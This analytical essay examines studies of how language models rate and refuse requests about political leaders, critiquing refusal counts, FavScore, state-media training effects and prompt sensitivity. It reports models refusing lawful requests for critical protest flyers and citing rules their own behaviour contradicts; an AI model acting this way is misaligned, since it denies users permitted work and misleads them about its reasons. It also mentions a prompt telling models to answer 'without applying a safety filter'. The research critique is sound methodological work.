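With five requests per leader, only large differences in refusals are strong evidence of unequal treatment. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for flyers about Xi and none about Trump. If it were equally likely to refuse for either man, five refusals in ten requests would all fall on the same man less than 1% of the time. It refused four requests for Erdoğan and two for Ishiba, which is much weaker evidence because a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about half the time.

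The models' explanations often don't match their behaviour. When Claude Sonnet 4 declined to write a flyer about Erdoğan, it cited a rule that "applies to any political figure, regardless of country", but it wrote every flyer about Trump and King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro also cited a general ban on criticising heads of state. Nearly all its responses about the Thai and Cambodian kings mentioned legal penalties or lèse-majesté, the crime of insulting a monarch. The Oversight Board warns that such explanations aren't reliable evidence of why a model refused. The explanations can still mislead users into believing that a consistent rule exists.

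### Taiwan and Turkey

Taiwan is the main exception among the permissive jurisdictions. It had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten, although its people can criticise their government freely. Claude Opus 4 refused 82.5% of requests to criticise Taiwan's authorities, compared with 47.5% for the other four permissive jurisdictions. For Claude Sonnet 4, the rates were 47.5% and 7.5%.

The figures for some other models need correcting. In the Board's table on Taiwan, the row for Gemini 3 Flash shows refusal rates of 25% for Taiwan and 2.6% for the other permissive jurisdictions. But the report's text puts the same model at zero refusals for every jurisdiction. The labels of six rows seem to be in the wrong places, which a simple calculation can show. Each jurisdiction had the same number of prompts, so a model's rate for all five permissive jurisdictions should be:

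*(4 × rate for the other four + rate for Taiwan) ÷ 5*

For the row labelled Gemini 3 Flash, this gives (4 × 2.6 + 25) ÷ 5, or about 7%, which is the text's figure for DeepSeek-V3. The row labelled DeepSeek-R1 gives 0%, the text's figure for Gemini 3 Flash. The rows labelled Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 match the text's figures for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the two OpenAI rows appear to be swapped. If the rows are mislabelled, the 25% refusal rate for Taiwan is DeepSeek-V3's, not Gemini 3 Flash's. The two Claude rows seem to be correct.

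The refusals about Taiwan may simply come from caution about anything connected with its dispute with China. Local law can't explain them, and a bias towards Beijing is an unlikely explanation because it wouldn't lead a model to protect President Lai from criticism.

Turkey is an exception in the other direction, with fewer refusals than its laws would suggest. The New Humanitarian lists China (45%, according to Calvert), Thailand, Cambodia and Saudi Arabia as the countries with the highest refusal rates. Taiwan is fifth, so Turkey must be lower, even though the Board chose it because it actively enforces laws against criticising the authorities. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer about Erdoğan. Refusals evidently follow something that overlaps with restrictive law but is not identical to it.

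### Why the models refuse

The Oversight Board says it can't determine the cause, but thinks it is probably a mixture of patterns in the training data, side effects of post-training, and companies' decisions about legal risk and government pressure. Suzor, a Board member who helped lead the research, adds in *An Export We Don't Want* that many of the effects could come from inadequate checks by the companies rather than deliberate censorship.

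The study also cannot separate the effect of speech laws from that of general repression, because the two coincide in the jurisdictions it covers. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political freedom, classes all five restrictive jurisdictions as "not free" and all five permissive ones as "free". Researchers would need to include free countries that enforce laws against insulting the authorities and repressive countries that don't.

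The Board emphasises that its requests came from Australia, where criticising these leaders is legal, and concludes that the models extend restrictive speech norms across borders. But a model responds to the text it receives, and the prompts didn't mention Australia. The flyer prompt mentioned "a protest in" the country concerned, so a model could reasonably assume that the user was in Thailand, where handing out such a flyer could be dangerous. It might then refuse to avoid endangering a protester, although the refusal would still deny a user in Brisbane a lawful flyer. Stating in the prompt that the user and the protest are both in Brisbane would test this explanation directly.

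The Associated Press emailed several AI companies about the Oversight Board's study and got no immediate replies, according to Tang (2026) in *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*. The Board wants companies to publish how they respond to government requests and to tell users when a legal restriction has affected an answer. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* points out that the Board can't make them do so, because it has no formal power over the companies whose models it tested.

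### When "don't protest" counts as approval

Models refused to answer the three yes-or-no questions 41% of the time for both permissive and restrictive jurisdictions. Balanced answers counted as refusals. When a model did answer, the Oversight Board counted "yes" as favourable on the questions about job performance and support, and "no" as favourable on whether there are good reasons to join a protest.

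The results seem contradictory because, by the Board's coding, the models were less favourable to restrictive governments on one question and more favourable on another. The odds that a model would recommend supporting the authorities were much lower for restrictive jurisdictions (an odds ratio of 0.12, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.82), but the odds of a "no" to protesting were higher (5.52, from 1.34 to 22.73). Answers on job performance did not differ significantly.

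The models' stated reasons largely explain the contradiction. Of the 232 responses against protesting in restrictive jurisdictions, 133 explicitly mentioned risk, compared with only 18 of the 145 for permissive jurisdictions. Excluding these responses leaves 99 for restrictive jurisdictions and 127 for permissive ones, so restrictive jurisdictions no longer have more. This calculation is rough, because some responses combined a warning about risk with praise for the government. Still, advice not to join a dangerous protest is a poor measure of approval.

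Llama 4 Maverick never recommended supporting the authorities of a restrictive jurisdiction, and it nearly always cited human rights in its reasoning. Yet for each of the five restrictive jurisdictions, it gave answers against protesting, which count as favourable.

The coding can't explain DeepSeek-V3's results for China, though. All 60 of its answers about Chinese authorities were favourable, and only a third of the prompts were about protest, so it must also have answered "yes" every time it was asked about job performance or support. DeepSeek-R1 gave favourable answers about China 84% of the time but about Turkey only 2% of the time.

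Low rates of favourable answers can also be misleading. Grok 4 Fast answered favourably about Turkey 0% of the time, China 2%, Chile 2% and the United States 3%. On these numbers alone, it would seem to rate Chile's democratic authorities no better than China's. The Board suggests that some models may answer unfavourably by default, perhaps because their developers don't want them to recommend supporting any leader. However, Grok was favourable to Taiwan 49% of the time, so a default can't explain all its answers.

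Models that refuse less have more influence on the averages. Suppose one model answers all 60 questions about a country and is favourable in 6 of them, while another answers only 6 and is favourable in 3. Their favourable rates are 10% and 50%, which average to 30%. Pooling the answers gives 9 out of 66, or about 14%, because 60 of the 66 answers come from the first model. In the Board's data, Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4 Fast produced most of the difference on support, and Llama and the two DeepSeek models produced most of the difference on protest. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Flash answered so rarely that they hardly affect these results.

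### Missing answers in FavScore

FavScore has a similar problem. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues excluded every response without a valid answer in the required format. They call these structural refusals, although the category also includes formatting errors. They then had a judge model classify the reasoning behind a sample of the valid answers as direct, hedging or a refusal.

Combining the two checks gives an estimate of how often each model really answered. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Mandarin, 66% of responses were valid, and the judge classed 33% of the sampled ones as direct. Multiplying the two gives about 22%. The table shows the same calculation for all eight models, assuming that the samples are representative:

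| Model | No valid answer, English | No valid answer, Mandarin | Direct answers, English | Direct answers, Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 8.0% | 89% | 81% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.0% | 33.9% | 49% | 22% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.0% | 0.4% | 74% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.9% | 24.5% | 76% | 68% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 0.3% | 68.5% | 99% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.5% | 12.9% | 97% | 77% |
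| Qwen3-235B | 3.4% | 1.6% | 96% | 97% |
| Ministral-8B | 3.6% | 0.0% | 96% | 98% |

A model can be evasive often even when few of its answers are missing. Llama gave a valid answer to almost every question in Mandarin, but in about half of those answers its reasoning avoided taking a position. The forced choice still turned each evasive answer into a grade, which counts as much toward the score as a grade backed by a firm argument.

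Missing answers also make the scores of individual leaders less precise. In Mandarin, Grok answered only about 12 of the 39 questions about each leader, so changing one answer by one grade moves a leader's score by about 0.05 instead of 0.017. And if Grok answered different questions for different leaders, their scores aren't strictly comparable. A leader could get a higher score just because the questions Grok answered about them were mostly about strength and determination.

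Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues advise caution with the results for Claude and for Grok in Mandarin, but argue that the missing answers are unlikely to bias the comparison between democratic and authoritarian leaders, because the refusals are split almost evenly between the two. For Grok in Mandarin, 50.4% of the refusals were about authoritarian leaders and 49.6% about democratic ones. Claude's refusals were split nearly as evenly in both languages. GPT-4o's refusals in Mandarin were less balanced, with 64% about democratic leaders, but only 8% of its answers were missing.

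Even if refusals are spread evenly across two groups of leaders, the missing answers may still differ in kind. Suppose a model answers 26 of the 39 questions about Telek, an authoritarian leader, with an average of 0, and 26 about his democratic neighbour with an average of +0.2, so the observed gap is 0.2. If safety training blocked the model's harshest answers about Telek, and all 13 missing ones would have been "strongly disapprove", his full score would be -0.33. If the neighbour's missing answers would also have averaged +0.2, the full gap would be 0.53, more than twice the observed one, even though the model refused equally often for both leaders.

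### How much the missing answers could change

The possible error has a limit, because every answer lies between -1 and +1. If f is the share of answers that are missing, m is the average of the observed answers and u is the unknown average of the missing ones, then:

*true mean = (1 − f) × m + f × u*

Setting u to -1 and then to +1 gives the lowest and highest possible values:

*(1 − f) × m − f ≤ true mean ≤ (1 − f) × m + f*

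Grok's observed average for democratic leaders in Mandarin is 0.239, but 68.5% of its answers are missing. The observed answers contribute 0.315 × 0.239, or about 0.075, to the true mean, which could be anywhere from -0.61 to +0.76. If the same share is missing for authoritarian leaders, whose observed average is -0.0084, their range is about -0.69 to +0.68. The two ranges overlap almost completely, so we can't tell from the observed answers alone which group Grok would rate higher.

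These are worst cases, in which every missing answer would have been at the same end of the scale. It is more informative to work out how different the missing answers would have to be to eliminate the gap. If the same share is missing for both groups:

*true gap = (1 − f) × observed gap + f × gap among the missing answers*

Grok's observed Mandarin answers favour democratic leaders by 0.247. This gap would disappear if the missing answers favoured authoritarian leaders by just 0.11. That is less plausible given that Grok's English answers, almost none of which are missing, favour democratic leaders by 0.24. But a researcher testing whether Mandarin changes Grok's ratings can't assume that the missing Mandarin answers resemble the English ones.

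The same calculation is more reassuring for the other models with many missing answers in English. Claude's gap of 0.149 would disappear only if its missing answers favoured authoritarian leaders by 0.30, which is about twice the size of the observed gap and in the opposite direction. Gemini's missing answers would have to favour them by about 0.75, which is hard to believe. The missing answers could still make either model's gap considerably larger or smaller than reported.

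## Whether the score survives a change of language, wording or setting

If a favourability score reflects how a model treats a leader, it should stay roughly the same when a researcher asks in another language, rewords the question or uses another version of the product. Language is the best-studied of these changes, and switching it often shifts scores by more than the gap between democratic and authoritarian leaders.

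### The Mandarin scores

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues put FavScore's 39 questions to the same eight models in Mandarin, and report that the models were more favourable to authoritarian leaders than in English. Two different changes could produce this result. The model may give everyone higher grades in Mandarin, or it may distinguish less between the two kinds of leader. The two can be separated as follows:

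*general rise = (change for authoritarian leaders + change for democratic leaders) ÷ 2*

*change in gap = change for democratic leaders − change for authoritarian leaders*

| Model | Authoritarian, English | Authoritarian, Mandarin | Democratic, English | Democratic, Mandarin | General rise | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | -0.03 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.00 | -0.05 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | -0.09 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.20 | +0.17 | -0.04 |
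| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.22 | +0.05 | -0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | -0.15 | 0.05 | -0.01 | 0.21 | +0.21 | +0.01 |
| Grok 3 Beta | -0.05 | -0.01 | 0.19 | 0.24 | +0.04 | +0.01 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.20 | +0.06 | -0.13 |
| Qwen3-235B | -0.08 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.20 | +0.13 | -0.07 |
| Ministral-8B | -0.21 | 0.28 | -0.02 | 0.31 | +0.41 | -0.15 |

In Mandarin, scores for authoritarian leaders rise by 0.17 on average across the eight models, but scores for democratic leaders also rise, by 0.10. Most of the increase for authoritarian leaders is therefore part of a general rise in leaders' scores. Gemini is the clearest example. Its average for authoritarian leaders moves from clearly negative to slightly positive, but it still favours democratic leaders by almost the same margin.

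DeepSeek shows the opposite pattern. Its average for democratic leaders stays at 0.20 and only the average for authoritarian leaders rises, so a general rise in scores can't explain the change. Missing answers can't explain it either. DeepSeek gave no valid answer to about 13% of the Mandarin questions, and the missing answers would have to favour democratic leaders by more than a full point on a two-point scale to restore the English gap.

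Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also tested whether the Wasserstein distance between the two groups of leaders differs between English and Mandarin by more than chance would explain. They randomly swapped leaders' English and Mandarin scores 10,000 times and counted how often the shuffled data gave a difference as large as the real one. The difference was significant for every model except Claude and Gemini. Grok's result is puzzling because its distance changes by only 0.01, the same as Gemini's, but its p-value is 0.03 and Gemini's is 0.80. Grok also has far more missing answers in Mandarin, which should make a small difference harder to detect.

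### A model that approves of everyone

Ministral's scores change the most, and they suggest that it answers "approve" to nearly every question in Mandarin. "Approve" counts as +0.33, so a model that always gave this answer would score 0.33 for every leader. Ministral's Mandarin averages are 0.28 for authoritarian leaders and 0.31 for democratic ones. It would get these averages by approving on all but about three of the 39 questions for a typical authoritarian leader, and on all but about one for a typical democratic leader. Other mixtures of grades could give the same averages, but if Ministral does approve of nearly everything in Mandarin, the small gap shows only that it rarely uses the other grades, not that it regards dictators and elected leaders as equals.

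The translation could contribute to this. Gemini 2.5 Flash translated the fixed parts of the prompts and native speakers reviewed them, but even a good translation of a word can be stronger or weaker than the original. If the Mandarin word for "approve" expresses milder support than the English one, a model can reasonably use it for more leaders. Researchers could check this by asking the same questions about people with no political role, such as athletes. If the scores for those people rise by as much, the wording of the translated scale is causing the increase.

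The F-scale results fit the same explanation. Agreeing with a statement on this questionnaire about authoritarian attitudes always counts as authoritarian, so a model that agrees more readily in Mandarin will score higher whatever the statements are about. All eight models scored higher in Mandarin, significantly so for four of them. Llama's average rose from 2.79 to 3.86, the only average above the midpoint of 3.5.

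In the role-model test, seven of the eight models named a larger share of authoritarian figures in Mandarin, and the difference was significant for five. A general readiness to approve can't explain this result because the test has no grades, though a looser reading of the Mandarin phrase for "role model" may contribute to it. The language of the prompt therefore probably affects which leaders a model favours, but by less than the raw Mandarin scores suggest.

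### Two scripts for one language

Comparing a model's answers to the same question in simplified and traditional Chinese avoids many of the problems of translation, because the question looks similar in both scripts. Mainland China introduced simplified characters in the 1950s, while Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau still mainly use traditional ones. The model's training texts in the two scripts differ because most simplified text comes from the mainland.

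Chang and colleagues gave their questionnaire to DeepSeek and GPT-4o in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. Ratings of Xi and of China were higher in Chinese than in English, and DeepSeek's rating of Xi was especially high in simplified Chinese. DeepSeek's answers were also more favourable to Western countries and leaders in English. GPT-4o showed a similar overall pattern, although it rated Xi much lower than DeepSeek did. It rated Biden and Hong Kong higher in English than in either form of Chinese.

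For DeepSeek, nearly all the differences between languages were statistically significant, including those between simplified and traditional Chinese. The exception was the United Nations, which it rated about the same in English and simplified Chinese. With so many repeats, even small differences can be statistically significant. But the word "favourable" means almost the same in both scripts, so its meaning is unlikely to explain the differences between them. These differences suggest that the body of text written in each script affects the ratings.

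### State media in the training data

In China, the government writes or selects much of that text. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) reports six linked studies of whether this affects what models write about governments.

The researchers searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training language models, for long passages that matched text in two collections of Chinese news. One collection contains 530,694 newspaper articles that follow scripts from the central government. The other contains 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. Matches appeared in 3.1 million CulturaX documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention particular political leaders and institutions,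 the share with matches ranged from 3% to 24%.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The rest had spread to other parts of the web, so a developer couldn't remove this material just by blocking official sites.

The training data of commercial models is secret, so the second study tested what those models had memorised. The researchers gave them the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for phrases typical of Chinese web text in general. The models were therefore probably trained on such material, but the test doesn't show that it changed the opinions they express.

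The third study provides the causal evidence. Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13B, an older Meta model that had seen little Chinese, and trained separate copies further on three kinds of Chinese text:

- news articles scripted by the government
- other state-controlled news, matched to the scripted articles by topic and date
- random web documents from CulturaX, without those that matched state media

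They then trained each copy to answer questions, using English examples, and compared its answers to 144 prompts about China with those of a model without the extra Chinese training. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but by less. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model said yes, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles said no and called China a democratic country.

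The matched news articles make this experiment much stronger, because without them the effect of the scripted articles could have come from their topics or from their being Chinese news. The effect was largest for prompts in Chinese, followed by languages that share characters with it, such as Japanese, as one would expect if the model associates the content with the writing system it learned it in.

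### From one retrained model to commercial chatbots

The next three studies looked for the same pattern in commercial models. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 political questions in Chinese and English and translated each pair of answers into the same language. Nine research assistants, who didn't know which prompt had produced which answer, chose the one more favourable to the Chinese government. They picked the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, they picked it about half the time, as they would by guessing.

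This design avoids FavScore's problem with the scale because the assistants only compare two texts. If Chinese answers were warmer about everything, or translation made them sound warmer, the answers about other countries should have been warmer too.

The researchers then used judge models on a larger set of 828 prompts. For questions about China, the Chinese prompt produced the more favourable answer in 68.8% of cases for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. Answers about the United States and the United Kingdom showed no clear pattern, but several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese. The result for China held for real users' questions that mentioned Xi or the Communist Party.

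These percentages show how often one answer is more favourable than the other, but not by how much. Suppose a model calls President Telek "respected" in Marenia's language and "well known" in English, and shows a similar small difference on nine questions out of ten. Its rate is 90%, and it would still be 90% if those answers called him a hero in Marenia's language and a tyrant in English. The percentages therefore can't be converted into points on FavScore.

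GPT-4o is the only model in both projects, and its results agree. In FavScore, its scores hardly rise overall in Mandarin, but the gap between its scores for democratic and authoritarian leaders shrinks by about a third. This is compatible with Chinese prompts making the model more favourable to China, Russia and North Korea but not to Western countries.

Waight and colleagues studied 37 countries, such as Hungary, Vietnam and Turkmenistan, that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of a particular language. They compared answers in that language with answers in English, using about 134 prompts for each country. For countries that score low on the World Press Freedom Index, an annual ranking by Reporters Without Borders, answers in the local language tended to be more favourable to the government than answers in English. The pattern held when they used Chinese or Spanish as the comparison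 language instead of English.

### What else could explain the difference

Waight and colleagues accept that none of the six studies is decisive on its own. The experiment with Llama shows that scripted news can change a model's answers, but that news was concentrated in extra training at the end. A commercial model is trained on the same material mixed with a vast amount of other text, and its developer then trains it further in ways that outsiders can't observe. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the difference in GPT-4o or Claude comes from state media.

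Ordinary Chinese writing may account for part of the effect, because the random web documents also made Llama more favourable to the government, even though the researchers had removed those that matched state media. People in China may sincerely write more positively about their country than foreigners. They may also avoid criticism because of censorship, in which case the state would have influenced the text without writing it. Comparing countries has a similar limitation, because countries with little press freedom also differ from freer ones in wealth and in how much their citizens publish online.

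The model may instead be adapting to its audience. Törnberg and Schimmel argue that models adjust political answers to whoever seems to be asking, and a prompt in Chinese suggests a user from China. A model that tailors its answers to this user might praise Xi without having learned to do so from state media. The questions about other countries can't rule this out, because the user would have less reason to care about those answers. Researchers could test it by asking in English and mentioning that the user lives in Beijing. If the answers become as favourable as the Chinese ones, the language matters less than what it suggests about the user.

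There is strong evidence that language changes how favourably models write about some governments, and that state-scripted text can cause such a change. It is less clear how much of the difference in commercial models comes from that text. Whatever the cause, a favourability score from one language is a poor guide to what users of another language will read.

### Small changes to the prompt

Wording can matter even within one language, but FavScore's main test uses only one version of each question. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues considered rewording the approval questions but decided they couldn't afford to. The best evidence on how much wording matters comes from a questionnaire about political views rather than leaders.

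Debevc and colleagues gave the Political Compass Test to eight openly available models from Google and Alibaba. The test has 62 statements with four levels of agreement, and places the respondent on an economic and a social axis, each running from -10 to +10. They varied eight features of the prompt, including the language, the instruction, the introductory context and the order of the answers. With personas included, there are 134,400 possible combinations, so they used a sample of 300 that covers the options for each feature evenly. This let them estimate how much each feature changed the result.

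Language was among the strongest influences, often shifting a model by 0.5 to 0.8 points. The wording of the instruction and the answer labels, such as letters or numbers, also mattered. Placing the options before the question had a smaller effect, and compressing the model to save memory generally had the smallest. The models' overall political positions were still recognisable across the 14 languages. As a share of the scale, the typical language shift equals 0.05 to 0.08 on FavScore, much less than the general rise in Mandarin for Claude, Gemini and Ministral.

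The order of the answers can make a model appear to hold a political position that it doesn't hold. A model that always picked the first option would score 0 on the economic axis and +4.36 on the social one, which looks like a strong authoritarian lean. Debevc and colleagues therefore reversed the answers, their labels, or both, and averaged the results. FavScore's prompt lists "strongly disapprove" first, so a model that prefers the first option would give all leaders lower scores. Reversing the list for half the questions would show whether this happens.

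Introductory text meant to prevent refusals can also change a model's answers. One version told the model to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". When models wrote out their answers before choosing a grade, this line raised agreement with a statement about the advantages of a one-party state by an average of 1.22 grades, and with a statement in favour of astrology by 1.20. The models seem to have become more willing to agree with any statement they were given.

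The answer format also matters, as Röttger and others had found by 2024. Debevc and colleagues compared choosing a grade immediately with writing an answer first and then grading it. On average, writing first moved the models by about 0.7 points on each axis, too little to rule out chance. With the Qwen models' "thinking" mode switched on, the shifts were 1.9 points on the economic axis and 1.5 on the social one. These figures are rough because only 12 prompts per model were the same in both formats. Still, the shifts are a reason for caution when comparing FavScore, where models explain themselves first, with the Harvard questionnaire, where they give only numbers.

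Setting the temperature to zero doesn't stop small changes in wording from affecting the score. Debevc and colleagues found that the total variation in the larger models' results stayed about the same at every temperature. As the temperature fell, less of that variation came from the spread of answers to a single prompt and more came from small changes to the prompt. For example, a model that gives "approve" a probability of 51% and "disapprove" 49% will always approve at temperature zero. This looks stable, but a trivial rewording could make the model always disapprove.

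### System prompts and personas

Telling a model to play a role can affect its score more than anything else. Debevc and colleagues found that Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, had an economic score of -2.73 without a persona, +6.94 with a free-market persona and -7.42 with a Marxist one, a gap of more than 14 points between the two personas. But most of the models told to be left-wing and authoritarian moved left on economics without giving more authoritarian answers on social questions.

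Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues did a similar test with Grok 4 on the F-scale, which runs from 1 to 6:

| System prompt | F-scale score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.97 |
| "Unhinged comedian" | 3.33 |
| "Conspiracy theorist" | 3.83 |
| Explicit instruction to take authoritarian positions | 5.00 |

The score of 5.00 mostly shows that the model follows instructions. The two middle scores are more worrying because they came from leaked internal prompts for Grok's own personas, which people could plausibly encounter in the product. A single score for "Grok 4" would describe neither. None of these tests asked about leaders, but a persona that changes a model's attitude to authority this much could well change its ratings of authoritarian leaders too.

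### The Washington Post's test

Developers often object that researchers' prompts don't resemble normal use. A newspaper test in June 2026 led to such a dispute. For The Washington Post, Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, asked six models more than two dozen questions about American politics, such as whether to abolish the electoral college. The system prompt limited answers to 30 words. A reporter then checked whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists the results:

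| Model | Only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Gab Arya | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

Arya comes from Gab, a right-wing social network that advertises the model's conservative principles. Gemini gave both sides in 93% of its answers.

Anthropic objected that the test doesn't reflect how most people use its products, and that Claude usually has more space for context. Google said it couldn't reproduce Gemini's one-sided answers, and OpenAI said it couldn't replicate the findings.

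Anthropic's objection is reasonable, because a model limited to 30 words may leave out the second side of an argument that it would include in a longer answer. Balance is possible within the limit, since Gemini managed it almost every time. But the limit could affect some models more than others, and the ranking would then partly measure how well models write short summaries.

Schaul asked every question five times and found that the balance of arguments stayed fairly stable. This repetition addresses the objection that the results were a fluke, but not the objection about length, because all five runs had the same length limit. The failed replications are hard to interpret without knowing which settings the companies used. If they asked the questions in their ordinary apps, both their results and the newspaper's could be accurate.

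An earlier study gives another reason to doubt the ranking. Schaul took the questions from researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford, who had asked for longer answers and had 10,000 Americans judge the slant. According to Stanford's business school, people in that study saw OpenAI's models as the most left-leaning, xAI's as the second most, and DeepSeek's as close to neutral. In the newspaper's test, DeepSeek came second and xAI's Grok was among the less one-sided models. The models, the length of the answers and the scoring method all differed between the two tests, so it isn't possible to tell which change moved DeepSeek. OpenAI's models came first in both tests, which makes that result more convincing.

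### Direct access, apps and web search

Schaul, Chang and colleagues, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues all questioned the models through the interfaces that companies provide for programmers. Ordinary users reach the models through an app, where the company adds its own system prompt and may personalise the answers or let the model search the web. Any of these could change a favourability score, so the studies' results may not hold for the answers people get in an app. The programming interfaces are still useful because they let researchers hold the settings fixed and compare models under the same conditions.

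Web search probably matters most for new leaders. FavScore's list includes Ahmed al-Sharaa, who took power in Syria in December 2024. The version of GPT-4o tested dates from November 2024, so it had to grade his handling of healthcare and the economy without having learned anything about his government. With web search, it could have found information about his record, but its score might then have depended on that week's news. A study could measure both effects by asking the same questions with search on and off, then repeating them a month later.

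### Repeated runs and new versions

Even repeating exactly the same prompt, the easiest check, can give different results. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran the F-scale three times per model at temperature zero. The standard deviation between runs, which measures their typical distance from the average, ranged from 0.08 for Claude in English to 0.40 for Qwen in Mandarin. Qwen's scores in the two languages differ by only 0.25, so the apparent effect of language is smaller than the variation between its Mandarin runs. FavScore was run only once, so its results don't show how much the score varies between runs.

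Chang and colleagues repeated their questionnaire at five temperatures. They report that average ratings varied by no more than 0.6 points on the five-point scale and that none of the differences was significant, and they conclude that a small number of responses is enough for an audit. Whether it is enough depends on the size of the difference the audit is meant to detect. DeepSeek's rating was 1.38 points higher than GPT-4o's for Xi, but only 0.46 higher for Putin and 0.35 higher for Macron. A shift of 0.6 points could hide or reverse the last two differences.

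New versions of a model can also differ considerably from old ones. Without a system prompt, Grok 3 Beta scored 2.73 on the F-scale and Grok 4 scored 1.97. That difference is five times as large as the one between Grok 3's scores in English and Mandarin. But when Waight and colleagues repeated three of their studies on newer models, the newer models all still gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. DeepSeek V4 Pro was very favourable to China in both languages. A comparison between languages would understate that lean, because it measures only the part that changes with the language.

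The Harvard questionnaire and FavScore, which rate individual leaders, date from March and May 2025, and neither appears to have published results for models released since then. The closest recent work, Vasilyev's study of American administrations, covers no foreign leaders. The available scores for Xi, Macron and most other heads of state therefore describe models in use in the spring of 2025, and the change from Grok 3 to Grok 4 suggests that these scores may not hold for later models.

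## Combining several measures into one index

Ratings, descriptions, name swaps and refusal counts can produce different results for the same model, which makes it hard to tell which model treats politicians most evenly. Some researchers therefore combine several measures into a composite index, which gives each model a single score.

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) explains how to build one. It deals with rankings of countries on matters such as competitiveness, but the main steps also apply to language models. The researcher chooses the components, converts them to a common scale, gives each one a weight, and adds them up:

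*index = w₁ × component 1 + w₂ × component 2 + …*

The weights add up to 1, so a component with a weight of 0.5 counts as much as all the others together.

According to the OECD, supporters of composite indices believe that a summary number can capture something real and that it gets the attention of the media and policymakers. Critics prefer to keep the measures separate because they consider the weights arbitrary. The OECD doesn't settle the dispute, but it calls weights "essentially value judgements", whatever method produces them.

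### The weights inside FavScore

FavScore is itself an index, with 39 questions as its components. All the answers use the same four grades, so they need no conversion, and every question has the same weight. The categories of question don't, because some contain many more questions than others. Suppose a model rates President Telek well on character and ability but poorly on everything else:

| Category | Questions | Share of FavScore | Telek's average |
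|---|---|---|---|
| Character and ability | 17 | 44% | +0.5 |
| Policies | 10 | 26% | -0.2 |
| Overall approval | 4 | 10% | -0.3 |
| Feelings | 4 | 10% | -0.5 |
| Outlook for the country | 4 | 10% | -0.2 |

Weighting by question, as FavScore does, gives a slightly favourable score:

*(17 × 0.5 − 10 × 0.2 − 4 × 0.3 − 4 × 0.5 − 4 × 0.2) ÷ 39 = +0.06*

Weighting the five categories equally gives an unfavourable one:

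*(0.5 − 0.2 − 0.3 − 0.5 − 0.2) ÷ 5 = −0.14*

The model's answers are the same under both weightings. If the other 22 questions keep their relative weights, Telek's score changes sign when character and ability make up about 35% of the total. The best weighting depends on what a researcher wants to measure. There is reason to give Telek's personal qualities less weight when measuring whether the model approves of his government than when measuring how it rates him as a person. But the 44% weight probably comes more from how many questions pollsters ask about these qualities than from a decision that they matter most.

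Overlapping questions also give a topic more weight. FavScore asks separately about the leader's handling of the economy and of jobs, and about whether the economy and employment will improve. Together, these four questions count as much as overall approval and four times as much as education. The OECD warns about this kind of double counting, but advises against removing components just because they are correlated, since they may still measure different things.

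Missing answers change the weights again, because FavScore averages whatever answers remain. If the model refused all ten policy questions about Telek, character and ability would make up 59% of his score, which would rise from +0.06 to +0.16.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues don't report results by category or with other weights. The weights affect their comparison of democratic and authoritarian leaders only if the gap between the two groups varies by category. It may well vary, since a model can rate a dictator as strong and decisive but rate his policies poorly. In that case, weighting the categories equally would probably widen democratic leaders' lead.

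### An average of four tests

Rozado's index measures political bias in general, and sentiment toward public figures is only one of its four components. The others are the count of Democratic and Republican phrases, a judge model's labels of policy recommendations as left, centre or right, and the average result of three political questionnaires. Each model wrote 30 policy recommendations on each of 27 topics and took each questionnaire ten times.

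These results come in different units, so Rozado standardised them:

*z = (x − μ) ÷ σ*

A model's z-score on each test is its result minus the average across models, with the difference divided by the standard deviation across models. The model's index is the average of its four z-scores, so each test has a weight of 25%.

Standardising changes the meaning of zero from no lean to the average of the models tested. Suppose three models score -0.1, -0.2 and -0.3 on a test where negative numbers mean a lean to the left. Their z-scores are +1.22, 0 and -1.22, so one model now has a positive score and another scores zero, although all three lean left. The index can therefore rank models but can't show that any of them is biased. Evidence for a general left-leaning bias has to come from the unstandardised scores on each test. Standardising also hides how much the models differ. Scores of -0.01,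 -0.02 and -0.03 would produce the same three z-scores, so a test on which the models barely differ counts as much in the index as one on which they differ widely.

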